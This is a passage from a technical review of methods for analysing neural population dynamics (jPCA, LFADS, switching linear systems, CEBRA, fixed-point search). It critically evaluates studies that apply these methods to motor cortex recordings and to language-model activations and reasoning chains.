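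They then simulated 218 neurons with no motor properties. Each neuron fired one bell-shaped burst of random height per condition, peaking slightly later than the neuron before it. jPCA at first returned noise, because the sequence was identical in every condition and step 2 had removed it. They then started the sequence 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, and jPCA returned circles. When all the neurons peaked together, jPCA returned no circles, even with shifted onsets.

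The subtraction causes this. If w₁ is the early wave and w₂ is the late wave, their average is (w₁ + w₂)/2, so step 2 leaves (w₁ − w₂)/2 in half of the conditions and its negative in the other half. Both are still waves passing through the population, so both rotate, in the same direction but from opposite starting points. This looks much like an orderly set of rotations whose phase depends on the starting state.

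Lebedev and colleagues also used regression to turn the recorded activity into a circle and into a figure of eight. Both fits also worked on conditions left out of the regression, though the regression could weight all 218 neurons, while jPCA works within six components.

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, extended the argument to 59 recordings from several brain areas and found a travelling wave in every data set. They showed that a wave is sufficient but not necessary for rotation within a condition. They also found that in somatosensory recordings during grasping, rotations appeared or disappeared depending on whether the smoothing window was 10 or 20 milliseconds wide.

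Rotation is therefore much weaker evidence that a dynamical system generates movement than it first seemed. Such a system could still generate movement, since a dynamical system can itself produce a sequence.

### Tests with surrogate data

In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) pointed out that the original simulations of velocity tuning gave every neuron the same lag relative to the hand. Real lags vary, with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds. When they added this variation to 200 simulated velocity-tuned neurons, jPCA found rotations about as strong as those in monkeys.

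They therefore designed a stricter test. It randomly reassigns each neuron's responses to different conditions. It then repeatedly swaps pairs of conditions, accepting only swaps that bring the covariance between neurons closer to the original, until the match reaches 95%. The shuffled data contain the same responses and have nearly the same covariance, but the responses grouped under one condition now come from different conditions in different neurons. If rotations remain, they did not depend on the responses being matched by condition across neurons.

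| Data | Ratio of skew-symmetric to free fit | p-value in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated velocity tuning with varied lags | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Simulated tuning to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, with lags | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Simulated sum of two rotations | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Recurrent network trained to reach | 0.74 | < 0.001 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.77 | < 0.001 |

The ratio does not distinguish these cases, since the monkey data score lower than both tuning models. The permutation test does distinguish them, and it groups the monkey data with the dynamical systems. It generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions to separate the cases. Michaels and colleagues note that it would also fail to detect a real dynamical system if all conditions happened to have the same phase.

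Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a more general test. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains that almost any pattern can turn up by chance in a large enough recording, so the test checks whether the pattern goes beyond simpler features of the data. Their method generates random data sets, called surrogates, that match the real one in its means and in its covariances across time, neurons and conditions. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* explains that the method samples from the highest-entropy distribution with those means and covariances, which adds no further structure. An experimenter runs jPCA on many surrogates and checks whether the real data rotate more.

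Another kind of evidence favours the dynamical reading. If neurons reflect external variables, a few basic response patterns should be enough to reconstruct the responses of every neuron. If a linear dynamical system produces the activity, the activity in a few basic conditions should be enough to reconstruct the activity in every condition, because the path from any starting state is a weighted sum of the paths from a few others. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* found that every data set from the visual cortex fit the first prediction and every data set from the motor cortex fit the second.

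But none of these tests shows where the dynamics come from. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained neural networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a 50-millisecond delay. In one version, they removed all connections between units in the same layer, so the network could not generate a rhythm internally. Its activity still rotated, because the network and the arm formed a feedback loop. In the reaching task, the skew-symmetric fit had an R² of 0.46, significantly above Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates (p = 0.01). A joint's angle and velocity also readily form a rotation when plotted against each other, since the velocity of an oscillation is a quarter of a cycle ahead of its position.

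Kalidindi and colleagues found the same in monkeys that held their arm still while a motor pushed it. The skew-symmetric rule fitted activity in somatosensory and parietal areas, which process feedback from the body, with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 in the motor cortex. Churchland and colleagues point out that the hand doesn't move for roughly the first 150 of the 200 milliseconds they analysed, so feedback from the body can't fully explain the rotations during reaching. However, a signal from another brain area could arrive in that time.

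The rule of motion may not be the same for every reach. *Reach-dependent reorientation of rotational dynamics in motor cortex* (2024) reanalysed reaching data and found that the plane of rotation differs between reaches, which standard dynamics models cannot explain. The safest conclusion is that motor cortex neurons are coordinated across conditions in a way that simple tuning with lags does not reproduce. It is still not known whether the motor cortex generates that coordination itself.

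### Why PCA turns smooth data into waves

jPCA starts with PCA, which can create oscillations before anyone looks for rotation. Suppose the similarity between population activity at two moments depends only on how far apart they are. The matrix of similarities then has the same value all along each diagonal. Apart from effects at the edges, the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine waves, and for smooth data the slowest wave captures the most variance. Michaels and colleagues warn that PCA on time-shifted copies of one signal therefore gives something close to a Fourier series, with patterns that no individual neuron shows. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on work by Shinn, make the wider point that dimensionality reduction optimises a statistical feature of the data and may not agree with the most intuitive explanation.

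A random walk has no plan at all, and PCA still draws a tidy curve through it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a walk that adds an independent random vector at each step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

They proved that for a long walk of n steps, in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position on component k follows cos(πkt/n), and its share of the variance is

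6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore explains 61% of the variance, the second 15%, the third 7% and the fourth 4%. The first six, the number jPCA usually keeps, together explain 91%. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which neuroscientists call the horseshoe.

The horseshoe also passes for a rotation. With θ = πt/n, the first two components are proportional to x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = ½ cos 2θ. Fitting dx/dθ = Mx to them with no restriction on M gives

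dx₁/dθ ≈ 0.85x₂ and dx₂/dθ ≈ −0.85x₁

The best free matrix is skew-symmetric for any number of components, so the ratio of the two fits is always exactly 1, which is higher than in any row of the table above. The rule accounts for 45% of the squared motion with two components and 76% with six.

This calculation leaves out step 2, since a single walk has no other conditions to subtract. If an experimenter subtracts the average of many conditions, each an independent walk from the same origin, the leading components all follow the same quarter of a sine wave, and activity only moves outwards. A random walk therefore does not explain the monkey results, in which dozens of conditions turn together. But it is a serious alternative explanation for rotations in any study that plots one trajectory, or the average of many.

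The residual stream is also a running sum, of the updates that the layers add. With 64 readings of 4,096 numbers each, it has far more dimensions than steps, so a random walk is a natural null model for it. The real updates are not independent and they grow in the later layers, but some departures from a simple random walk have little effect on the PCA results. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that if the steps share a constant drift, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as before. If each step partly continues the last, the first components explain even more of the variance. PCA would therefore show a curved path, with a few components explaining most of the variance, even if the updates were independent.

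### Counting rotations in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as remarkably low-dimensional, partly on the basis of such a path. They also report rotations, but they did not use jPCA. For each of the 4,096 units, they plotted the activation at the 64 sublayers (two per layer) against its gradient (its rate of change across sublayers). They counted rotations by adding up the changes in the path's direction and dividing by a full turn. The units made 10.74 rotations on average, and about zero after a random shuffle of the layer order. They compare these paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that a system would repeat forever if undisturbed but leaves after the slightest disturbance.

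If a value goes up and down, plotting it against its own gradient has to produce a rotating path. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot while the gradient is positive, and left in the lower half while it is negative. Each reversal bends the path clockwise by half a turn, so two reversals complete a loop. A share price would also produce this rotation, because the second axis is computed from the first. In jPCA, the two axes are different combinations of neurons, so a steady lag between them is a finding about the data.

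The number of rotations is unremarkable as well. Sixty-four readings give 62 changes of direction to add up. A random walk reverses at half of these points, and 31 reversals would make 15.5 turns. But the formula always takes the shorter way round from one direction to the next, so it counts some sharp zigzags backwards. For a walk with independent Gaussian steps, and a gradient computed as half the difference between the next reading and the previous one, this happens at about 15% of the reversals:

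15.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.146) ≈ 11 turns

If we use differences between neighbouring readings instead, the expected number is about 8. The published formula gives clockwise turns a negative sign, so the reported 10.74 is presumably a magnitude. Llama's activations are not a random walk, and the close match between 10.74 and 11 may be partly luck. Still, a count of 10.74 isn't evidence that the activations have more structure than a random walk.

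The comparison with shuffled layers does not support the result. Fernando and Guitchounts do not specify whether they recomputed the gradients after shuffling the layers. If they kept each activation with its original gradient, the shuffled path passes through the same points in random order. Every order is as likely as its reverse, which turns by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average is zero for any data. If they recomputed the gradients, the count should have gone up, because a shuffled series reverses direction at about two thirds of its points and a random walk at only half. The reported value is near zero, which suggests that they kept the original gradients.

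In either case, the shuffle destroys the continuity that every running sum has, so it can't show that anything beyond continuity caused the rotations. A better control would shuffle the updates and add them up again. This would keep the size of every step and the start and end points, and change only the order of the updates. A claim about periodic orbits would need even more evidence, because the rule of motion changes from layer to layer.

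A fairer search for rotations would follow the original method, treating many prompts as conditions and subtracting the average over prompts at every layer. It would then compare the fit with fits to both Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates and the shuffled updates. Any claim that activity rotates across layers when a model lies needs the same controls.

### Moving activations to another point

Fernando and Guitchounts also intervened on the model's activations. They laid a grid, typically ten by ten, over the plane of the first two principal components. They converted each grid point back into a vector of 4,096 numbers and substituted it for the model's own activation at the input to a chosen layer. The prompt was "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They followed the altered activation through the next 12 sublayers to see whether it returned to its undisturbed path, as it would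 near an attractor.

After a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, the paths recovered fairly well. After a move at layer 0 they often ended up far away, and a move at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. (The abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which fits these results poorly.)

The recovery is better evidence than the rotation count. If each layer added a vector that didn't depend on the current state, the displacement would never shrink, so a random walk of that kind can't explain the recovery. What the later layers add must depend on the displaced activation.

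It is less clear whether the computation recovers along with the path. A vector rebuilt from two components has the average value in every other direction, so the replacement removes nearly everything specific to the prompt. The path may return to its usual place in the plane while that content stays lost, because the plane mostly reflects what all passages have in common. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. Measuring the distance in all 4,096 dimensions and checking whether the model still predicts the same next token would test whether the computation recovers.

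## Fitting a dynamical model to recorded activity

jPCA fits a single linear rule to trial averages, so it misses whatever differs between one reach and the next. Latent factor analysis via dynamical systems (LFADS) fits a nonlinear rule to single trials. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, built it from recurrent neural networks, which keep an internal state and update it at every time step with the same weights.

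### How LFADS works

LFADS treats the spikes in a trial as the noisy output of a dynamical system. One network, the generator, turns a starting state into spikes. Another, the encoder, works in the opposite direction and estimates which starting state probably produced the recorded spikes. For a trial with spike counts x₁ to x_T, the steps are:

1. The encoder reads the whole trial forwards and backwards and computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian. LFADS draws the generator's initial state g₀ from it.
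2. At each time step, a network called the controller computes another Gaussian, from which LFADS draws an input uₜ. The controller receives the encoded spikes and the generator's latest factors. This step is optional.
3. The generator updates its state: gₜ = RNN(gₜ₋₁, uₜ).
4. A linear map reduces the state to a few factors: fₜ = W₁gₜ + b₁.
5. Another linear map and an exponential turn the factors into firing rates, which are therefore always positive: rₜ = exp(W₂fₜ + b₂).
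6. The spike counts follow a Poisson distribution with those rates: xₜ ~ Poisson(rₜ).

Ideally, training would maximise log P(x), the log probability of the recorded spikes. This would require averaging over every possible initial state and input, so LFADS maximises a lower bound:

log P(x) ≥ E[Σₜ log Poisson(xₜ | rₜ)] − KL(g₀) − Σₜ KL(uₜ)

The first term rewards rates that make the recorded spikes likely. Each KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term penalises a Gaussian from the encoder or controller for moving away from a fixed one centred on zero. If the fixed Gaussian for an input has standard deviation s, moving the mean to 2s without changing the variance adds a penalty of 2 units of log probability. The controller should therefore use such an input only if it makes the spikes at least e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Sussillo and colleagues think of inferred inputs as surprise, because they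 should appear only when the generator cannot produce the data by itself.

### What LFADS found in brains

*Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) applied LFADS to recordings from the motor cortex of macaques and people. The inferred firing rates were precise on single trials and predicted the subjects' behaviour accurately. The inferred inputs revealed perturbations that correlated with the subjects' choices. Combining non-overlapping recording sessions that spanned months improved the estimate of the dynamics.

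Removing noise can greatly improve decoding. In *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias*, Shah, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied a participant in a brain-computer interface trial who attempted finger movements. A linear decoder of finger position reached an R² (the share of variance it explained) of 0.46 from smoothed spikes and 0.66 from the rates that LFADS inferred. When they trained the decoder on only the last quarter of the session, R² was 0.24 from smoothed spikes and 0.67 from the LFADS rates.

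Analysing single trials matters most when each trial has a different history. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) studied rats that had to learn that a foraging patch runs out of reward if they stay. They used LFADS and found that, in early sessions, prefrontal activity shifted in nearly opposite directions after a reward and after no reward. In late sessions, both shifts pointed more towards the state that precedes leaving the patch, as expected if the rats had learned the rule.

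### A good fit with the wrong dynamics

These results depend on the inferred rates, but many different dynamical systems can produce the same rates. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath, 2022) tested this with simulated neurons driven by a three-dimensional chaotic system. The paper compared a gated recurrent unit (GRU) generator, the type of recurrent network in the original LFADS, with a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) generator, in which a network computes the state's rate of change and adds it to the current state.

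The GRU needed 10 dimensions to match the fit of a three-dimensional neural ODE. Versteeg and colleagues found that the true state could explain 94% of the variance in the neural ODE's state, but at most 69% of the variance in the GRU's, in a version with 50 dimensions. Even the best GRU therefore contained much activity that the simulated system did not have. An experimenter with real data would not notice this, because the fit looks good and the true state is unavailable.

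Shah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating a family of pendulums under different strengths of gravity. Standard LFADS fitted the data well, but its generator had a cluster of fixed points (states at which the activity would not change) that all the pendulums shared. Each fixed point had its own frequency of oscillation, and the model had to select the right one through the initial state. When Shah and colleagues added a per-trial bias, an input that stays constant within a trial, the new generator had one fixed point per trial, which moved smoothly along a curve as gravity changed.

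They repeated the comparison on recordings from a monkey making 107 kinds of reach. The two versions predicted the arm's movement equally well, with scores of 0.842 and 0.844, but standard LFADS again had a cluster of fixed points shared across reaches, while the new version had one for each kind of reach. A researcher who fitted only one version could have reported its fixed points as a property of the motor cortex. With the per-trial bias, the plane of a 2.5 Hz rotation turned with the direction of the reach, as in the reanalysis of reaching data described above. The rotation's frequency also changed slightly, which earlier analyses of trial averages had missed.

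Inferred inputs add another ambiguity. If the input could be as complex as the state, a generator that only adds uₜ to gₜ₋₁ could reproduce any recording by setting uₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁, and the dynamical equation would not constrain the data. Pandarinath and colleagues therefore require the input to be much simpler than the state. LFADS enforces this with the KL penalty and a small number of input dimensions, both of which the experimenter has to choose.

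LFADS can also make the opposite error. If an input arrives the same way on every trial, it is predictable from the initial state, so the generator can learn it as internal dynamics. In Kalidindi and colleagues' simulated network, for example, activity rotated only because of feedback from an arm. If LFADS were fitted to the network's activity without data from the arm, it would probably learn a generator that rotates on its own.

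### What LFADS could add in a language model

A language model has a known update rule, visible input tokens and no spike noise, so most of what LFADS does for a neuroscientist is unnecessary there. LFADS would still be easy to run on activations. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* adapted it to calcium imaging in mice, which produces continuous fluorescence traces, by replacing the Poisson distribution with a Gaussian. The same change would suit a residual stream. Sussillo and colleagues also let the generator receive observed variables, so a researcher could supply the tokens instead of inferring them. But a small state leaves out most of the earlier text, and anything that attention retrieves from that text would still look like an outside input.

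The standard encoder uses the whole run to infer the initial state. If two runs differ only because of a random token draw, it would probably infer different initial states for them, which could mislead an investigator into thinking the model had planned the difference from the start. The calcium imaging study used an encoder that reads only up to the current moment, which made the inferred inputs easier to interpret. An audit that looks for early plans would need to apply the same restriction when inferring the initial state.

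The remaining use of a fitted model is compression. A researcher who has all the weights may still want a short description of how activations change over a long chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. For this purpose the fitted model should be as simple as possible, because a recurrent network with dozens of dimensions is not much easier to understand than the activations.

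### Switching between simple rules

A switching dynamical system is simpler than LFADS. It has several linear rules and a hidden label s, called the regime, which determines the rule that applies at each step:

P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

zₜ₊₁ = A_s zₜ + b_s + ε

Here z is the activity, usually after dimensionality reduction, ε is noise, and T holds the probabilities of moving between regimes. To fit the model, researchers alternately estimate the probability of each regime at each time step, using the current rules, and refit each rule by least squares, weighting the time steps by those probabilities.

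Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted such a system to chains of thought from eight language models. They recorded the final layer's vector at the end of each sentence and discarded very small changes between sentences. This left about 40,000 transitions from 9,800 chains, only about four per chain. Forty principal components accounted for about half of the variance. When they fitted one linear rule to all the data, the errors formed clusters, so they chose four regimes. On new chains, the switching model predicted the next sentence's vector with an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the single linear rule.

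The two models differ in more than the switching, because the single rule used the full activations and the switching model used the 40 components. Carson and Reisizadeh also report a fairer comparison, in which both models use the 40 components. There the R² was 0.74 with four regimes and 0.58 with one. (They do not explain why the four-regime model scores 0.74 here and 0.68 elsewhere.)

Part of that gain could come from hindsight. Forward-backward inference, the standard way to estimate regimes, uses the whole sequence, including the sentence the model is supposed to predict. If the linear rule's errors were pure one-dimensional Gaussian noise, assigning each error to a "high" or "low" regime after seeing it would explain 64% of their variance. Carson and Reisizadeh define their regime probabilities by the sentences up to the current one but say they computed them with forward-backward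 inference, so it is unclear how much hindsight affects their result.

They suggest that the regimes are phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or getting stuck in a loop. But the corpus combines several models and benchmarks, so some clusters may reflect differences between models or tasks instead. The fitted rules also transferred poorly between models. A system fitted to Llama 2 70B on one set of problems had an R² of 0.73 on those problems, 0.65 on other problems with the same model, and 0.48 on the original problems with Mistral 7B.

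Their most safety-relevant test concerned misinformation. They inserted misleading prompts into chains of about 50 sentences and, at each step, asked the language model whether a false claim was true. A system with three regimes predicted whether Llama 2 70B would end up endorsing the claim with 88% accuracy, compared with 55% for a linear model and 68% for a recurrent network. They did not report how well the language model's own latest answer about the claim predicted the outcome, although they had recorded that answer at every step. This comparison matters because an auditor needs the activations only if they give an earlier or better warning than asking the model.

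### CEBRA embeddings

The choice of space matters as much as the choice of rule, because the directions that PCA keeps may not be the ones along which activity changes in an orderly way. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced an alternative called CEBRA, which trains a neural network to turn the activity recorded at each moment into a short vector, so that moments the experimenter considers similar end up close together.

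For each reference moment z, the experimenter picks a positive example z₊, which should be close to it, and several negative examples z₋, which should not. The version used on language models minimises

L = −log [exp(z·z₊/τ) / (exp(z·z₊/τ) + Σ exp(z·z₋/τ))]

The vectors have unit length, so z·z₊ is the cosine of the angle between them, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive example from the whole set. With nine negatives and an untrained network that treats all ten examples alike, this probability is 1/10 and the loss is 2.3. Training lowers the loss by pulling the positive closer and pushing the negatives away.

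With CEBRA, the experimenter can choose positive examples by behaviour, such as moments when a rat was in the same place, or by closeness in time. In recordings from the hippocampus of rats on a 1.6-metre track, CEBRA trained on position and direction of travel located the rat with a median error of 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm when the labels were shuffled. Unlike LFADS, CEBRA does not model how the activity arises or what comes next, so a researcher who wants to study dynamics has to fit a dynamical model afterwards.

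### Comparing base and reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, combined CEBRA with a switching dynamical system. They compared four base models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with existing versions fine-tuned for reasoning. The models solved problems from four benchmarks, three of them mathematical. Harrasse and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each sentence, trained CEBRA with neighbouring sentences as positives, and fitted the switching system to the resulting vectors. They chose the number of regimes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs the fit against the number of parameters.

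They used four measures:

- The effective number of states is the exponential of the entropy of the time spent in each regime. It equals the number of regimes if all are equally common.
- Persistence is the share of steps on which the regime stays the same.
- Transition structure is the average distance between the rows of T and a uniform row, in which every regime is equally likely to come next.
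- The spectral gap is 1 − |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of T. A small gap means that the system takes a long time to forget which regime it was in.

Harrasse and colleagues consider transition structure the most consistent difference between base and reasoning models, because it rose in all four pairs. But it is nearly determined by two of their other measures, persistence and the number of regimes, K. The distance between a row and the uniform row is the total amount by which the row's entries exceed 1/K. If there are five regimes and the system stays put 80% of the time, the other four entries share 20%, so none of them can exceed 1/5. The distance is then exactly the persistence minus 1/K, regardless of which regimes tend to follow which. The table shows Harrasse and colleagues' averages, with the base model first in each cell, and this prediction in the last column.

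| Base model | Effective states | Persistence | Transition structure | Persistence − 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

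The prediction is within 0.02 of every reported value, so the rise in transition structure means only that the reasoning models had more regimes or stayed in them longer. The spectral gap in the 1.5B reasoning model was 0.07, but it would be about 0.26 if the model switched evenly among its regimes. Some regimes or groups of regimes must therefore be harder to leave than others.

The larger number of regimes in the two smaller Qwen models could also be due to the amount of data. BIC's penalty for an extra regime grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the benefit grows in proportion to the amount of data. Reasoning models usually write much longer chains of thought, which provide more data, so BIC could select more regimes for them even if the dynamics were the same.

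### Does reasoning training make states more persistent?

In the table, persistence rises clearly in two pairs and barely changes in the other two. Harrasse and colleagues found a larger difference when they fixed the number of regimes at five and used only arithmetic problems that both models had solved. For the 14B pair, persistence rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the average stay in a regime lengthened from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences. Because both models had solved these problems, differences in correctness cannot explain the result.

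But fixing the number of regimes creates another problem, as Harrasse and colleagues themselves prove. If a model has more regimes than the data need, it can split one regime into identical copies and jump between them without changing the fit. Suppose a system has two equally common regimes and an 80% chance of staying in its current regime at each step. If the model splits one regime into two copies and picks between them at random whenever the system stays in that regime, measured persistence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, although the model predicts exactly the same data.

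Five regimes are probably too many for the base version of the 14B model, for which BIC selected fewer than four on the same benchmark, but not for the reasoning version, for which it selected more than six. The splitting would therefore lower the persistence of the base model in particular. With the number of regimes that BIC selected, the order was in fact reversed, at 0.81 for the base model and 0.75 for the reasoning model. (That analysis also included problems that one or both models had failed.)

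Sentence length also affects persistence. If a reasoning model split each thought into two sentences and changed nothing else, half of its transitions would fall within a thought, and a persistence of 0.71 would rise to 0.86. However, the most direct evidence is that persistence fell as Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces.

### Shuffled sentences and other controls

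CEBRA could create persistence on its own, since it places neighbouring sentences close together in its embedding. Harrasse and colleagues retrained it using random, non-adjacent sentences from the same chain as positive pairs, and the reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The retrained version no longer favours neighbours, but it still places all the sentences of a chain close together, so a regime could persist because it reflects the problem rather than a stage of reasoning.

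They also shuffled the order of the sentences before fitting the switching system. For the 14B reasoning model on arithmetic problems, the average stay in a regime fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences. They conclude that the regimes depend on the coherent order of the reasoning. But the shuffle has the same weakness as the shuffled layers in the analysis of rotations, because it destroys continuity along with everything else. Take a number that follows one linear rule with no regimes:

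zₜ₊₁ = 0.8zₜ + ε

If an analyst calls positive values one regime and negative values another, the number stays in the same regime on 80% of steps, compared with 50% after shuffling. A better control than shuffling would fit a single linear rule to the real chains, simulate new chains from that rule, and run the whole analysis on the simulated chains.

Better prediction than a single linear rule is stronger evidence for regimes, because continuity alone does not produce this gain. In the two benchmarks with full results, R² rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the gain became negative after shuffling. The gain could still arise without distinct modes of reasoning, since several linear rules can also approximate one curved rule. It was also larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training creates richer switching.

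The regimes correspond to recognisable kinds of text. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role, such as retrieving a fact or checking a result. In the 1.5B reasoning model, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. The labels came from the text alone, though, so a reader could already make these distinctions without the activations.

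### Swapping, transplanting and pruning

Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their tests as causal. In one, the state-swap test, they kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned them to the regimes, and the predictions became much worse. This alters only the fitted model. The language model doesn't run during the test, so its activations stay the same. Similarly, swapping the summer and winter rules in a weather model would worsen its forecasts without changing the weather. The test shows that the fitted rules differ, but not that the language model uses regimes.

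The transplant does change the language model's activations. While a base model writes its answer, the procedure repeats these steps every 20 tokens:

1. Convert the current activation into a CEBRA vector with the reasoning model's encoder, and find the nearest regime.
2. Look up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model's transition matrix.
3. Calculate how the predicted next vector would change if that regime were far more likely.
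4. Convert the change back into an activation vector, rescale it to a set length and add it to the residual stream.

Harrasse and colleagues tried this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the transplant, the model solved between 22% and 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts.

That baseline is zero only because of how they selected the problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts. Some of the improvement would therefore appear without any intervention. The comparison needs new attempts by the unmodified model, and others with a random vector of the same length. The vector also may not transfer a way of switching between regimes. The reasoning models stay in the same regime about 80% of the time, so the most likely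 next regime is usually the current one, and the procedure mostly pushes the base model to stay in its current regime.

The pruning test is more practical. Harrasse and colleagues had reasoning models begin four answers to each problem and stop after a quarter of the token budget. They scored these partial answers partly by how much time the model had spent in regimes associated with wrong answers. They then continued the one with the best score, generated more answers, and chose the final answer with a fixed formula. They compared this method with self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one.

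Pruning was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.5 percentage points on average. If pruning had no effect and the combinations were independent, 11 or more wins would occur about 0.3% of the time. The individual gains are much less certain, because each combination had only 18 to 50 problems. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from 21 problems on which the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 22 points between runs.

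The regime scores came from labelled right and wrong answers, so they work much like a probe for correctness. The result shows that activations early in an answer help predict whether it will be correct. Showing that the switching model contributes to this prediction would require finding that the same pruning procedure does worse with an ordinary linear probe trained on the same labels.

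## Locating fixed points and attractors in a known network

When researchers fit a dynamical model to brain recordings, the model may have fixed points that the brain doesn't. This risk also applies to *JEDI* (2026), which searches for fixed points in dynamics inferred from the motor cortex. Researchers who have an artificial network's update rule can avoid the problem by using the rule to search for fixed points directly. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced a way to do this for recurrent networks.

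### How the search works

Write the rule as hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ), with the input held constant. The speed at a state h is the length of the step F(h) − h, and the search minimises half its square:

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

1. Run the network on its task and select several hundred of the states it passes through.
2. Starting from each one, adjust h numerically to lower q. A state where q is zero is a fixed point, and a state where q is very small is a slow point.
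3. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of F. It describes how a small displacement changes in one step.
4. Read the eigenvalues of J.

Running the network forwards finds only stable fixed points. Minimising q also finds saddles, which attract activity along most directions and repel it along a few.

| Eigenvalue | Effect on a small displacement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at each step (fast decay) |
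| 0.99 | Shrinks to 37% in about 100 steps (memory) |
| 1.02 | Doubles in 35 steps (instability) |
| 0.9 ± 0.3i | Turns 18° and shrinks by 5% at each step (damped oscillation) |

Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where an eigenvalue near 0 indicates memory, instead of one near 1.

Consider a network of two units, a and b:

a → 0.5a + 0.49b

b → 0.99b

J has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.99. If a receives a pulse of 1, the activity halves at each step and has nearly vanished after ten. If b receives the pulse, the activity spreads to a, and both units are at 0.90 after ten steps and 0.37 after 100. The memory lies along (1, 1), but only input to b enters it. The memory's encoder axis is (1, 1), a right eigenvector of J, and its decoder axis is (0, 1), a left eigenvector.

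The network's only true fixed point is zero, but q is only 0.0001 at (1, 1), compared with 0.125 at (1, 0). A search that accepts small values of q will therefore also return points along the line through (1, 1). If the larger eigenvalue were exactly 1, every point on that line would be a fixed point, and the line would be a line attractor.

### Memory and choice

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs, which requires eight memory states. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory state, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. They then varied the strength of a pulse that normally flips one remembered sign. With stronger pulses, the network's activity came closer to a saddle, until the pulse was strong enough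 for the activity to cross over to the new attractor.

That was a perturbation test. To demonstrate an attractor directly, a researcher likewise has to displace the activity slightly and see whether it returns.

A second network had to output the average of the last two pulses. It had only two true fixed points, and it stored the two pulse values on a sheet of slow points. Activity there drifted noticeably over 1,000 seconds but hardly at all during a 30-second trial, so the memory lasted long enough for the task.

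Mante and colleagues (2013) trained a recurrent network on the same motion-or-colour task as their monkeys and used fixed points to explain how it could make context-dependent choices. In their explanation, as Neuroscience News reports, the network accumulates evidence along a line attractor, and a selection vector determines which evidence enters the attractor.

The two-unit example shows how this can work. Suppose motion evidence arrives at a and colour evidence at b. The network then accumulates colour evidence and loses motion evidence. If the context swaps the roles of the two units, the network accumulates motion evidence instead, still along (1, 1). Only the selection vector changes, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Both kinds of evidence enter the network in either context, as they did in the monkeys' prefrontal activity.

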